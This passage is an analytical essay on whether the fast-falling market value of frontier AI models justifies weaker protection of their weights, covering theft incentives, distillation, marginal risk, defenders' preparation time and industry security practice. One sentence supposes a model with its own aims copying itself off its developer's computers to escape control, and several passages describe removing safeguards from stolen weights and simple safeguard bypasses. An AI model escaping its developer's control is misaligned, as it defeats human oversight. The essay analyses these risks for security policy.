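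Two more motives on the list have little to do with money. Activists might steal weights to publish them, which would cost the owner all of V. Banerjee thinks this unlikely, because activists lack the skill and a state would suffer diplomatically if it revealed that it had stolen an American model. A model that had developed aims of its own might also copy itself to other computers to escape its developer's control, and falling market prices would not discourage it.

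### When a smaller prize deters attackers

A thief will attempt a theft if p × W is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, W is the value of the stolen weights to the thief, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of getting caught. The argument from short commercial life is right that if free equivalents arrive sooner, W falls and fewer attackers will pay for a difficult operation.

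Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen model is worth $20 million a month to a spy agency and leaves nothing of lasting value, and that an attempt to steal it has a 20 percent chance of success. If a free equivalent is 24 months away, a successful theft is worth $480 million (W), and the agency should be willing to spend up to $96 million on the attempt. If the equivalent is six months away, the agency should spend at most $24 million. A developer with a short lead can therefore deter the agency with much weaker protection. Low spending on protection may then be partly justified, as well as predictable, because the threat is smaller and a theft that is never attempted does no harm.

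In the example, though, the short lead deters only operations that cost between $24 million and $96 million. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives RAND's budget figures for different attackers: up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state, and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. A $10 million operation is worth attempting with either lead.

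Lasting benefits weaken the deterrent further. If the agency also expects to keep something worth $500 million, such as access to an enemy's power grid, it should be willing to spend up to $124 million with the short lead and $196 million with the long one. The shorter lead then cuts its maximum budget by 37 percent instead of 75 percent.

A state may also have already broken into an AI company's network as part of a wider operation. The SolarWinds hackers corrupted one company's software updates, which gave them backdoors into 18,000 organisations, and then chose more than 200 of them to exploit. If an AI company had been among the 18,000, going after its weights would have taken far less effort than starting a new operation.

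The bigger problem is that g isn't a market price. Covino and Delaney expect China to use stolen models to find unknown software flaws and write malware that is harder to detect, in support of its existing operations against American infrastructure. A military planner may place a high value on an advantage that lasts only a few months, if those are the months that matter. The amount customers would pay for the same model is almost no help in estimating that value.

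### Stealing, downloading and distilling

A thief willing to wait can download an equally good model for free. Downloading it carries no risk of exposure, and its safeguards are as easy to remove as a stolen model's. Waiting makes sense for most criminals and small states, for companies that want a cheap model to build on, and for many military uses. The Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, according to Covino and Delaney. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* discusses how states will train models such as GLM and Kimi further to make cyber weapons.

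Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give a state an advantage over its rivals, because they can download it on the same day. A company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its network as soon as an attacker can use it to look for them. A state that wants an advantage values stolen weights because others don't have them, much as the owner does. But the owner competes with every other AI company, while the state may care only about a few adversaries.

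Waiting for a free model is also risky, because the companies that now publish their best weights could stop. A state that plans its intelligence work around free models might then have no new ones to use.

Distillation through a paid account is faster, and it suits a company that wants to sell something similar. MeriTalk reports that, according to American security agencies, Chinese firms have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. But the closed model will refuse many of the requests that would be useful to a weapons programme, and the developer can cut off access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves. Brundage adds that distillation may fall short where a lot depends on the base model, in which case an attacker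 would still want the weights.

A criminal gang or a commercial rival has less reason to steal a model if it can soon download a comparable one or distil the original. An intelligence service that wants to act before its adversary is ready has much less reason to wait. The argument for waiting fails entirely when the developer hasn't released the model, because then there is nothing to distil and usually nothing comparable to download.

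### Unreleased models

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) points out that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public sees them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not release it for months (Delaney and Acharya, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). A thief who takes a model at this stage benefits for the whole internal period as well as the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to catch up.

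Three cases give a rough idea of how long that would have been.

| Model | Months inside the company | Months from release to an open-weight match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 10 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

The internal periods have different starting points: GPT-4's runs from the end of training, and Mythos Preview's from its first use by Anthropic's staff. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders count o1-preview's ten months from November 2023, when an early form of the work existed under the name Q*. A thief at that point might have got something much weaker than o1-preview. The last row assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos Preview, but the only evidence for that is from simulated hacking.

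Even so, the time a thief has to benefit from stolen weights seems to have shrunk a lot, which supports the argument from short commercial life. Buck and Anders think competition is the main reason companies now release their models sooner. They say this could reverse if a company's models sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, since it would then feel less pressure to release them and could keep the best ones for itself. AI Frontiers' version of *The Hidden AI Frontier* also warns that the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that companies may never release some important systems.

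The same development would make those models more valuable to a thief, because a model that speeds up its owner's research can speed up the thief's as well. G and m would rise together. By the earlier formula, a thief that has a model for six months and uses it to do research twice as fast gains six months of progress. If the model makes research three times as fast and the thief has it for a year, the gain is 24 months.

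Banerjee suggests another reason for a thief to target unreleased models. A company that discovers a theft will tighten its security, so an attacker may get only one good chance. Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances, since security is hard. But an attacker who expected only one would be foolish to use it on a model that will soon have a free equivalent. Fast depreciation may therefore redirect the most capable attackers towards the newest weights without reducing their number much.

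None of this supports spending less on protecting unreleased models. The owner hasn't begun to earn money from them, so V and W are both at or near their peak. The argument from short commercial life applies to models that have been on sale for some time, and a developer that is always preparing a new model will have at least one to which it doesn't yet apply.

### Weights and methods

If weights age so quickly, a developer might do better to protect the methods that produced them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 20 experts to set out five security levels for methods, matching the existing five for weights. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better network design, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running models more cheaply.

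Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A thief who steals a method still has to train a model, but can use the method to improve every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have used it to make successive generations of language models more useful.

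Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. A thief who acquired eight months' worth of new methods could, on average, train an equally good model with half the computing power. But the thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers. Epoch AI notes that some methods, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more in larger training runs, so a thief with little computing power benefits less from them than leading developers do.

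Methods go out of date too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them and how soon somebody else thinks of them. They don't estimate how common each kind is. Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. They were judging what would help a safety researcher, not a rival developer, but they also doubt that the companies have many important technical secrets. The main examples they could think of are now public. One was a rule for how far to increase a model's size and training data together, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published it.

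Buck and Anders infer this partly from how close open-weight models are to closed ones. They concede that the inference is imperfect, because developers probably used a lot of distillation to train the open-weight models. A company can copy a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them, so it may be further behind in methods than its benchmark scores suggest. The evidence is mixed, but I think only a few methods stay useful for longer than any model does.

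Methods are also much harder to guard. Dean estimates that stealing a model in a month would require getting about 2 terabytes out of a company, but stealing a useful share of that month's secrets would require only about a kilobyte. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, though the two figures imply a factor of about two billion. Around a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce secrets from memory, and Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain some. Participants in RAND's workshop thought even an idea as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

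Nevo calculates that if 50 staff members can copy a secret and each is 98 percent certain not to leak it, the chance that at least one does is nearly two in three. With a thousand people, the chance is about the same even if each is 99.9 percent reliable. A developer can limit copying of the weights to very few people, but researchers need to know the methods to do their work. At RAND's highest security level for methods, staff could not move between the most sensitive projects, and the company would restrict their travel and might house them on site.

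Nobody has publicly documented a theft of closed frontier weights, but in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

Brundage concludes that protecting weights is better than protecting secrets. Secrets are valuable only because someone with computing hardware can use them to produce better weights or get more out of existing ones, so in the end it matters who has the most capable weights. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, but their holders routinely keep them safe because few people need to handle them. Brundage would also require several people to agree before anyone moved the weights out of a data centre.

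This argument is more persuasive about what a developer can defend than about what a thief wants. A state with plenty of its own chips can use a stolen method to train weights that no American data centre controls. Large file sizes also offer less protection than they seem to, since a thief who compresses the weights first might finish sending them out in days instead of months.

A developer can't save money by protecting its methods instead of its weights, because the weights reveal the model's architecture and some of the techniques behind it. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, Banerjee thinks a thief might also extract secrets by asking the model for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat security for methods as an addition to security for weights. They think a company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth security level and its methods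 at only the second, if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

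## Whether a model that has lost its market value is still dangerous

Justifying low spending on security requires premise 4, that weights with little market value can do little harm. But a model's price depends on its relative capability, meaning how much better it is than its rivals, while the harm it could do depends on its absolute capability, meaning whether it can help with a particular harmful task at all. When a better rival is released, the older model loses market value but can still help with the same harmful tasks.

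In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner makes a similar distinction between AI policies. Some have what Toner calls a frontier target, meaning the best models of the day, whatever those can do. Others have a fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job.

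### A model that customers have left

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude models could turn published security fixes into attacks on software that hadn't yet received them. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. With their safeguards switched off, the weaker models that Anthropic was selling to the public could also build such attacks, though fewer of them. Anthropic has since released several better models, and most customers have probably moved on from the old ones, but the old weights are still just as capable of building these attacks.

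Old weights can still become less harmful as defenders fix the software flaws that the model can find. Toner mentions the idea that defenders could use each new generation of models against attacks by the last one, and thinks it works to some extent in some cases. But how fast people repair their software doesn't depend on how fast customers switch models. A web browser that updates itself may be repaired before customers switch, and the control system of a water plant years after.

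If somebody used a stolen model to attack Firefox, the harm would fall on the browser's roughly 200 million users, its maker Mozilla, and the services whose passwords the attacker obtained. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim.

### The marginal-risk argument

There is a better way to defend low spending, which relies on marginal risk and doesn't depend on market value at all.

5. A theft matters only for what the thief can do with the weights that it couldn't have done without them.
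6. An equally capable open-weight model is available to everyone.
7. The thief could use that open-weight model for the same harmful purposes.

Therefore the theft adds almost no harm.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of models whose developers publish the weights. The same steps work for stolen weights. One use they assessed was automated searches for software flaws, for which they rated the marginal risk of open models as low.

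| Step | Finding flaws with open models, early 2024 | Finding flaws with stolen weights, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | The same attackers run a closed model without its safeguards |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | They also have open-weight models a few months behind |
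| Existing defences | Layered protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own tools | The same, plus early access to restricted models |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Depends on how far the stolen model exceeds the best open one |
| Ease of defending | AI helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Depends on how long fixes take to reach users |
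| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools than attackers | A theft takes that advantage away |

The low rating from 2024 does not apply to theft, because it depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers, and a thief who takes the best closed model gets the best tool the defenders have. The rating also depended on defenders investing in using their tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved.

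The results also vary widely by type of harm. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open models, because anyone can adapt such a model to depict a particular person and there is no good defence. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left out part of the analysis. A claim that stealing a given model would add no risk has to specify the harm, and each harm needs its own analysis.

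Premise 5 depends on an unstated choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues note that an analyst can measure marginal risk against the world as it is or against a hypothetical alternative. Suppose three companies each have a closed model, and the models are equally capable and badly guarded. Once a spy agency has stolen one, it gains little from stealing the others, so each company can say that protecting its own model would achieve nothing while its rivals' models are exposed. Each may be right about its own model, but the agency still gets a model it would not have had if all three companies had protected theirs.

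### When the open model is not equal

Premise 6 is about timing. Until an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the thief has a model that nobody can download, and the stolen model is already losing customers during that period. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a typical frontier version has lost half of its early market share about four months after launch. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, then for about two months a model has lost at least half its early share but is still better than any open-weight model. By then its market value has fallen a long way, but the marginal risk from its theft has barely changed.

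Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, the argument for protecting the old model less mostly holds. A developer could then reasonably relax its security, provided that the same weights aren't part of a newer product.

An open-weight model may match a closed one on average but be ahead or behind on the task that matters (premise 7). CAISI estimated, for example, that GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. AISI warns against using its own estimate, also for hacking, to infer anything about other abilities. A developer therefore can't use an index of overall ability to show that stealing its model would add no biological risk.

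Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may work better for biological weapons than for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts at such filtering. Several studies found that it greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Another group found its own version of filtering ineffective. Whether filtering can work for hacking is an open question, because attacking software and protecting it require much the same knowledge.

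Open-weight developers might filter biology out of their training data while a closed developer keeps it and relies on blocking dangerous questions. The open model could still match the closed one at programming, and customers might treat the two as interchangeable. But a stolen copy of the closed model would contain biological knowledge that the open one lacks. People outside the companies can't easily tell how common this is today.

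The newest models have no open-weight equal, so premise 6 is false for them. Nor can we assume that an equal will arrive on schedule. AISI cautions that its estimated lag of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen since it began testing. An average lag is the least reliable guide to exceptional models, which are the ones a capable thief would most want.

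### Preparation time

AISI uses "preparation time" to mean the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capability might become available without the same safeguards. Toner's term, "adaptation buffer", covers slightly more, because the buffer begins once people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. Either forecasting a dangerous capability earlier or delaying its spread would therefore lengthen the buffer.

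Defenders can use this time for work that involves no AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that adaptation matters more as the number of developers grows, because it becomes harder to control who builds and gets advanced models. Toner's examples for hacking include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new models' abilities into widely used security products, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack.

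A theft shortens the preparation time for everyone the thief might attack. Suppose that a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out today, that an open-weight model will match it after G months, and that defenders need D months to get ready. Without a theft, people are exposed only if D is longer than G, and then for D − G months. If a thief takes the weights on release day, they are exposed to that thief for all D months. The theft therefore adds

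min(D, G)

months of exposure, meaning whichever of the two is shorter. With an open-weight lag of six months, it can add up to six.

| Time defenders need | Exposure without theft | Exposure after theft on release day | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | None | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months |

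A theft four months after release would add at most two months, and a theft after the equally capable open model appeared would add none. A theft before release does more damage than any theft in the table, because the thief can use the model before outside defenders know what it can do.

The danger changes over the months in the table. Until an open-weight model matches the stolen one, only the thief and anyone it shares the weights with can use that capability to attack, but after that anybody can. The open model's release is therefore worse for most people than a theft by one spy agency. The theft still endangers the agency's targets, especially in the early months, when they are least prepared.

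### Repairs that take weeks and defences that take years

The first row of the table is close to the normal time for repairing software. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. This is well within a six-month lag, so most defenders who start on release day should finish before attackers can download an equal model. But half of the repairs take longer than 43 days, and attackers are much quicker. The same article reports that one attacker turned a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in nine hours.

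A new model can help a great deal with finding and fixing security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to better techniques for directing the models and filtering their output.

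Publishing a fix for a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, and similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after costing about as much.

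Layered protection, one of the defences Kapoor and colleagues counted on, therefore seems less reliable than it was. When an earlier Claude model built attacks on Firefox, Anthropic concluded that the browser's other layers would have contained them. GLM-5.3 got past those layers using a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but secrecy helps less when a model can learn enough from the published code. Ament and colleagues recommend delivering fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. They make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

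These results mean that preparation time protects users from a stolen model only if it is long enough for defenders to find a flaw, write a fix and get that fix onto users' machines. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which shortens D for browsers, but many other products update more slowly.

Biological threats belong in the last row of the table. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei worries that AI could make it quick to develop a weapon from a dangerous virus, while defending against one would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks, but says experts would have better lists. Most of these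 measures would take more than six months to deliver.

How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how quickly defenders can respond. If they can fix a flaw in weeks, keeping the weights secret for six months can prevent nearly all the extra exposure, even if the model becomes public afterwards. Against biological threats, defenders need 36 months, and keeping the weights secret until an open model catches up gives them only six. Protecting closed weights can't solve that problem by itself while other developers publish equally dangerous models. But biological threats could do far more harm, so delaying them by six months may be worth more than completely preventing a wave of browser attacks.

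### Staged access to Mythos

Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The paper was written by Anthropic employees, and the company has an interest in showing that the programme succeeded. The total may also include vulnerabilities that have not been fixed.

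In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Defenders therefore had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a roughly comparable model that anyone could run.

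A thief who copied the weights in April could have eliminated most of that time. Mythos Preview was probably earning Anthropic much less than it could have then, because the company was refusing most potential customers. Its revenue at the time would have been a poor guide to how well the weights needed guarding.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two products share one base model. Fable 5 has conservative safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 drops some of them and is available to a small group of partners. Anthropic said in November that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share an underlying model. A Fable customer can't easily use the model for hacking, but someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and have the equivalent of Mythos.

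The danger of a theft depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. CAISI measures roughly this when it tests American closed models. If a developer's restricted and public products run on the same weights, guarding the restricted product's copy well doesn't protect them when the public product's copy is poorly guarded.

Z.ai also staged its release, but it gave its security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, Axios reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is about a third of the median time companies took to fix a critical flaw in 2025. The partners may have found some problems in that time, but few of the resulting fixes can have reached all users.

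### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

If preparation time is valuable, publishing the weights of a dangerous model raises much the same problem as letting someone steal them. The American AI industry argued about this in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation.

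On July 24, companies including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights help more people build on AI, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models aren't automatically safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them and may not notice when the models fail. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

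Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Critics including David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or hostile states from using them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

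The two sides agree on more than the accusations suggest, and disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter treats this as likely, by analogy with open-source software, where many people can look for flaws and fix them. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants to settle the question case by case through testing.

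The letter's argument is fairly strong when applied to hacking, since a defender can use a model to fix the flaw that the same model would let an attacker exploit. But that doesn't mean attackers and defenders should get the model on the same day. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which publication would have removed. The argument is much weaker in biology, because having the same model as the attacker does little to speed up clinical trials or stockpile masks. The letter also warns that closed models are easy to breach. If so, one obvious response is to protect them better.

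Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten took a neutral position in August. He expects the damage from criminals with open models to provoke a government reaction long before it becomes catastrophic, because the public resists preparing for threats but reacts strongly once harm occurs. He predicts that hacking will cost billions and that somebody will then act. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI should make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would probably come first and serve as a warning. On this view, campaigning for a ban in advance would waste political support that other causes need more.

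The best objection to this, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between a small improvement and an enormous one. He thinks it more likely that attacks would also become more frequent, or that the hacking alone would be enough of a warning, but this is a judgement about politics with little evidence for or against it.

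The reasoning applies even less well to theft. The public can react when a criminal empties bank accounts, but a state that uses stolen weights to enter foreign networks will try to keep the intrusions hidden. Alexander also relies on closed models being about six months ahead of open ones, which would give aligned AI systems time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. Someone who steals a closed model at release has it at the start of those six months.

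### Whether a short lag makes secrecy futile

Someone could accept all of this and still object that secrecy isn't worth the effort if it lasts only a few months. Toner argues that a task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Toner compares trying to stop this spread to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

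The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that even nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls were partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Copying a published model requires no comparably scarce material.

These arguments are convincing against trying to keep a dangerous capability secret forever. Guarding one company's weights until rivals catch up is a much smaller task, because it requires only that a developer keep control of its own property, without public surveillance or a treaty. Toner opposes indefinite restrictions, but she values the fact that developers now keep frontier models private and that open equivalents appear only later, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen that delay.

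The formula for added exposure gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter lag weakens the case. As an invented example, suppose each additional month of exposure costs outsiders $200 million.

| Open-weight lag | Harm added by theft at release, if defence takes 12 months | Harm added by theft at release, if defence takes 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $2.4 billion | $300 million |
| 6 months | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
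| 2 months | $400 million | $300 million |

The objection is right about slow defences, because the harm that secrecy can prevent shrinks in proportion to the lag. For quick repairs, a shorter lag makes no difference until it is shorter than the time the repair takes. In both cases, the harm doesn't depend on how fast the owner's profits fall. Secrecy becomes useless only as the lag approaches zero, or when the defenders have no use for the extra time.

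Defenders may fail to use the delay. Toner warns that it could be too short, that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could be extremely difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. If a company spends heavily to guard its weights but gives no defender early access, the delay will do little to help defenders. The value of protecting weights depends partly on early-access programmes such as Glasswing, and on whether people install the fixes.

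The release of GLM-5.3 was a chance to see what happens when the delay ends. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster. Lambert expected more attacks, but thought they would look like existing trouble speeding up rather than a sudden jump.

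A flood of critical vulnerability disclosures soon followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because many may show defenders finding flaws before attackers did, as preparation is meant to help them do. Lambert thinks the strain on security teams looks like the system working.

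The comparison between April and October has a bigger problem. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If GLM-5.3's release did limited harm, that head start may be part of the reason. A thief with Mythos Preview's weights in April would have faced software that nobody had yet fixed. A fair test would require attackers and defenders to get such a model on the same day, and no such case is publicly known.

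## Whether short product lives have in fact reduced protection

The argument from short commercial life predicts that developers protect their weights less than they would if the same models stayed valuable for longer. Low security today doesn't establish this, because it could have other causes. Nor does rising security refute it, since a developer could double its security budget every year and still spend less than it would if each model sold for a decade.

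Better evidence would show protection varying with product life while other things stay roughly the same. Researchers could compare industries, models from the same company, or the months before and after a free rival appears. It would also count if someone who sets a security budget gave short product life as a reason for cutting it, though people don't always know or admit why they spend what they do.

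### Surveys of other industries

Economists have twice asked American research managers how their companies keep the profits from an invention. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 executives in 130 lines of business to rate each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh used a 1994 survey in which managers at 1,478 research laboratories estimated the share of their innovations that each method had effectively protected. Both surveys treated products separately from the processes used to make them.

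| Method | Levin and colleagues: products | Levin and colleagues: processes | Cohen and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being first) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

Respondents to the earlier survey rated lead time far more effective than secrecy at protecting products. Levin and colleagues attribute secrecy's low score to companies wanting customers to see and buy a new product, which opens its technology to inspection. So although the result seems to support the argument that a company has little reason to hide a product it will replace before anyone can copy it, secrecy may have scored low for a different reason.

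Customers use a closed AI model without having a copy of it. In this respect, its weights are more like a manufacturing process than a product. For processes, secrecy did better than patents in both surveys, and better than every other method in the later one.

If lead time over competitors made secrecy unnecessary, companies that relied more on lead time should have relied less on secrecy. But Levin and colleagues found that, for processes, respondents who rated lead time highly tended to rate secrecy highly too. Cohen and colleagues found in a later survey that the two mostly varied independently, though they call that result fragile.

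Secrecy also seems to have become more important over time. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was among the two most effective ways of protecting products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues don't know what caused the change.

Neither survey recorded how long products stayed on sale, but we can roughly compare industries with fast and slow turnover. In the later survey, secrecy protected 60 percent of new products in semiconductors, where chips soon go out of date, and 54 percent in drugs, which can sell for decades. It protected 44 percent in computers and 47 percent in communications equipment. Each percentage comes from fewer than 50 laboratories, and the figures show no consistent link between turnover and secrecy.

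The managers were also judging which protections worked, not reporting how much they spent on them. One communications manufacturer told Cohen and colleagues, "One advantage of secrecy is it is cheap." Confidentiality agreements are cheap, but a data centre that can keep out a foreign intelligence service is not. A company with a short-lived product might keep using cheap measures and refuse to pay for expensive ones, and these surveys wouldn't detect it.

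### Dresses and films

The argument fits fashion best. Raustiala and Sprigman (2006), in *The Piracy Paradox*, point out that fashion companies take costly steps to protect their brand names but mostly accept that others will copy their designs. The argument predicts this difference, because a brand can last for generations while a design often lasts a season.

Raustiala and Sprigman's explanation doesn't carry over to AI, however. They argue that copying does designers little harm and may even help them. People buy fashion partly for status, so once cheap copies have spread a style, customers who want to stand out buy the next one. Nobody abandons an AI model because too many other people have it. American law also left clothing designs unprotected, which would have limited what designers could do about copying even if they had cared more. Several designers supported a bill in 2006 that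 would have protected designs.

Weak protection may also cause short product lives, rather than the reverse. The abstract of *Faster Fashion* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2021) cites an industry observer who complained in 1916 that copies of an expensive design appeared within 48 hours. The observer saw only one remedy, "multiplicity and rapidity of design", which would keep copyists always behind. On this account, designers replaced their products quickly because they couldn't protect them. If AI developers behave similarly, short product lives and weak protection would occur together even if the first had no effect on the second.

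Films also lose value fast, usually taking much of their cinema revenue in the first few weeks. Studios respond by trying to protect them until release. The Motion Picture Association (2015), the big studios' trade body, publishes security guidelines for the outside companies that handle their films, and owns the Trusted Partner Network, which assesses those companies. Davies, who runs the network, says in *A Clearer Path to Stronger Security* that 90 percent of its members work on unreleased material.

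Film studios still protect their films, concentrating on the period when exclusivity is worth most. This is evidence against the argument that a short commercial life weakens the incentive to protect a product. Film is an imperfect test, however, because a film can earn money for decades and copyright protects it after release.

Films also show that low security is poor evidence of a weak motive. The studios plainly want to keep unreleased films secret, but Davies reports that 96 percent of the network's assessments found security gaps. Persistent problems across the industry included weak passwords and a lack of multifactor login, which RAND lists at SL1, its lowest security level. Roseveare (2026), in *Content security inseparable from overall cybersecurity*, reports the network's view that most of the companies have basic policies but apply the technical controls inconsistently from day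 to day. Compliance with the guidelines is voluntary.

### What AI developers have done

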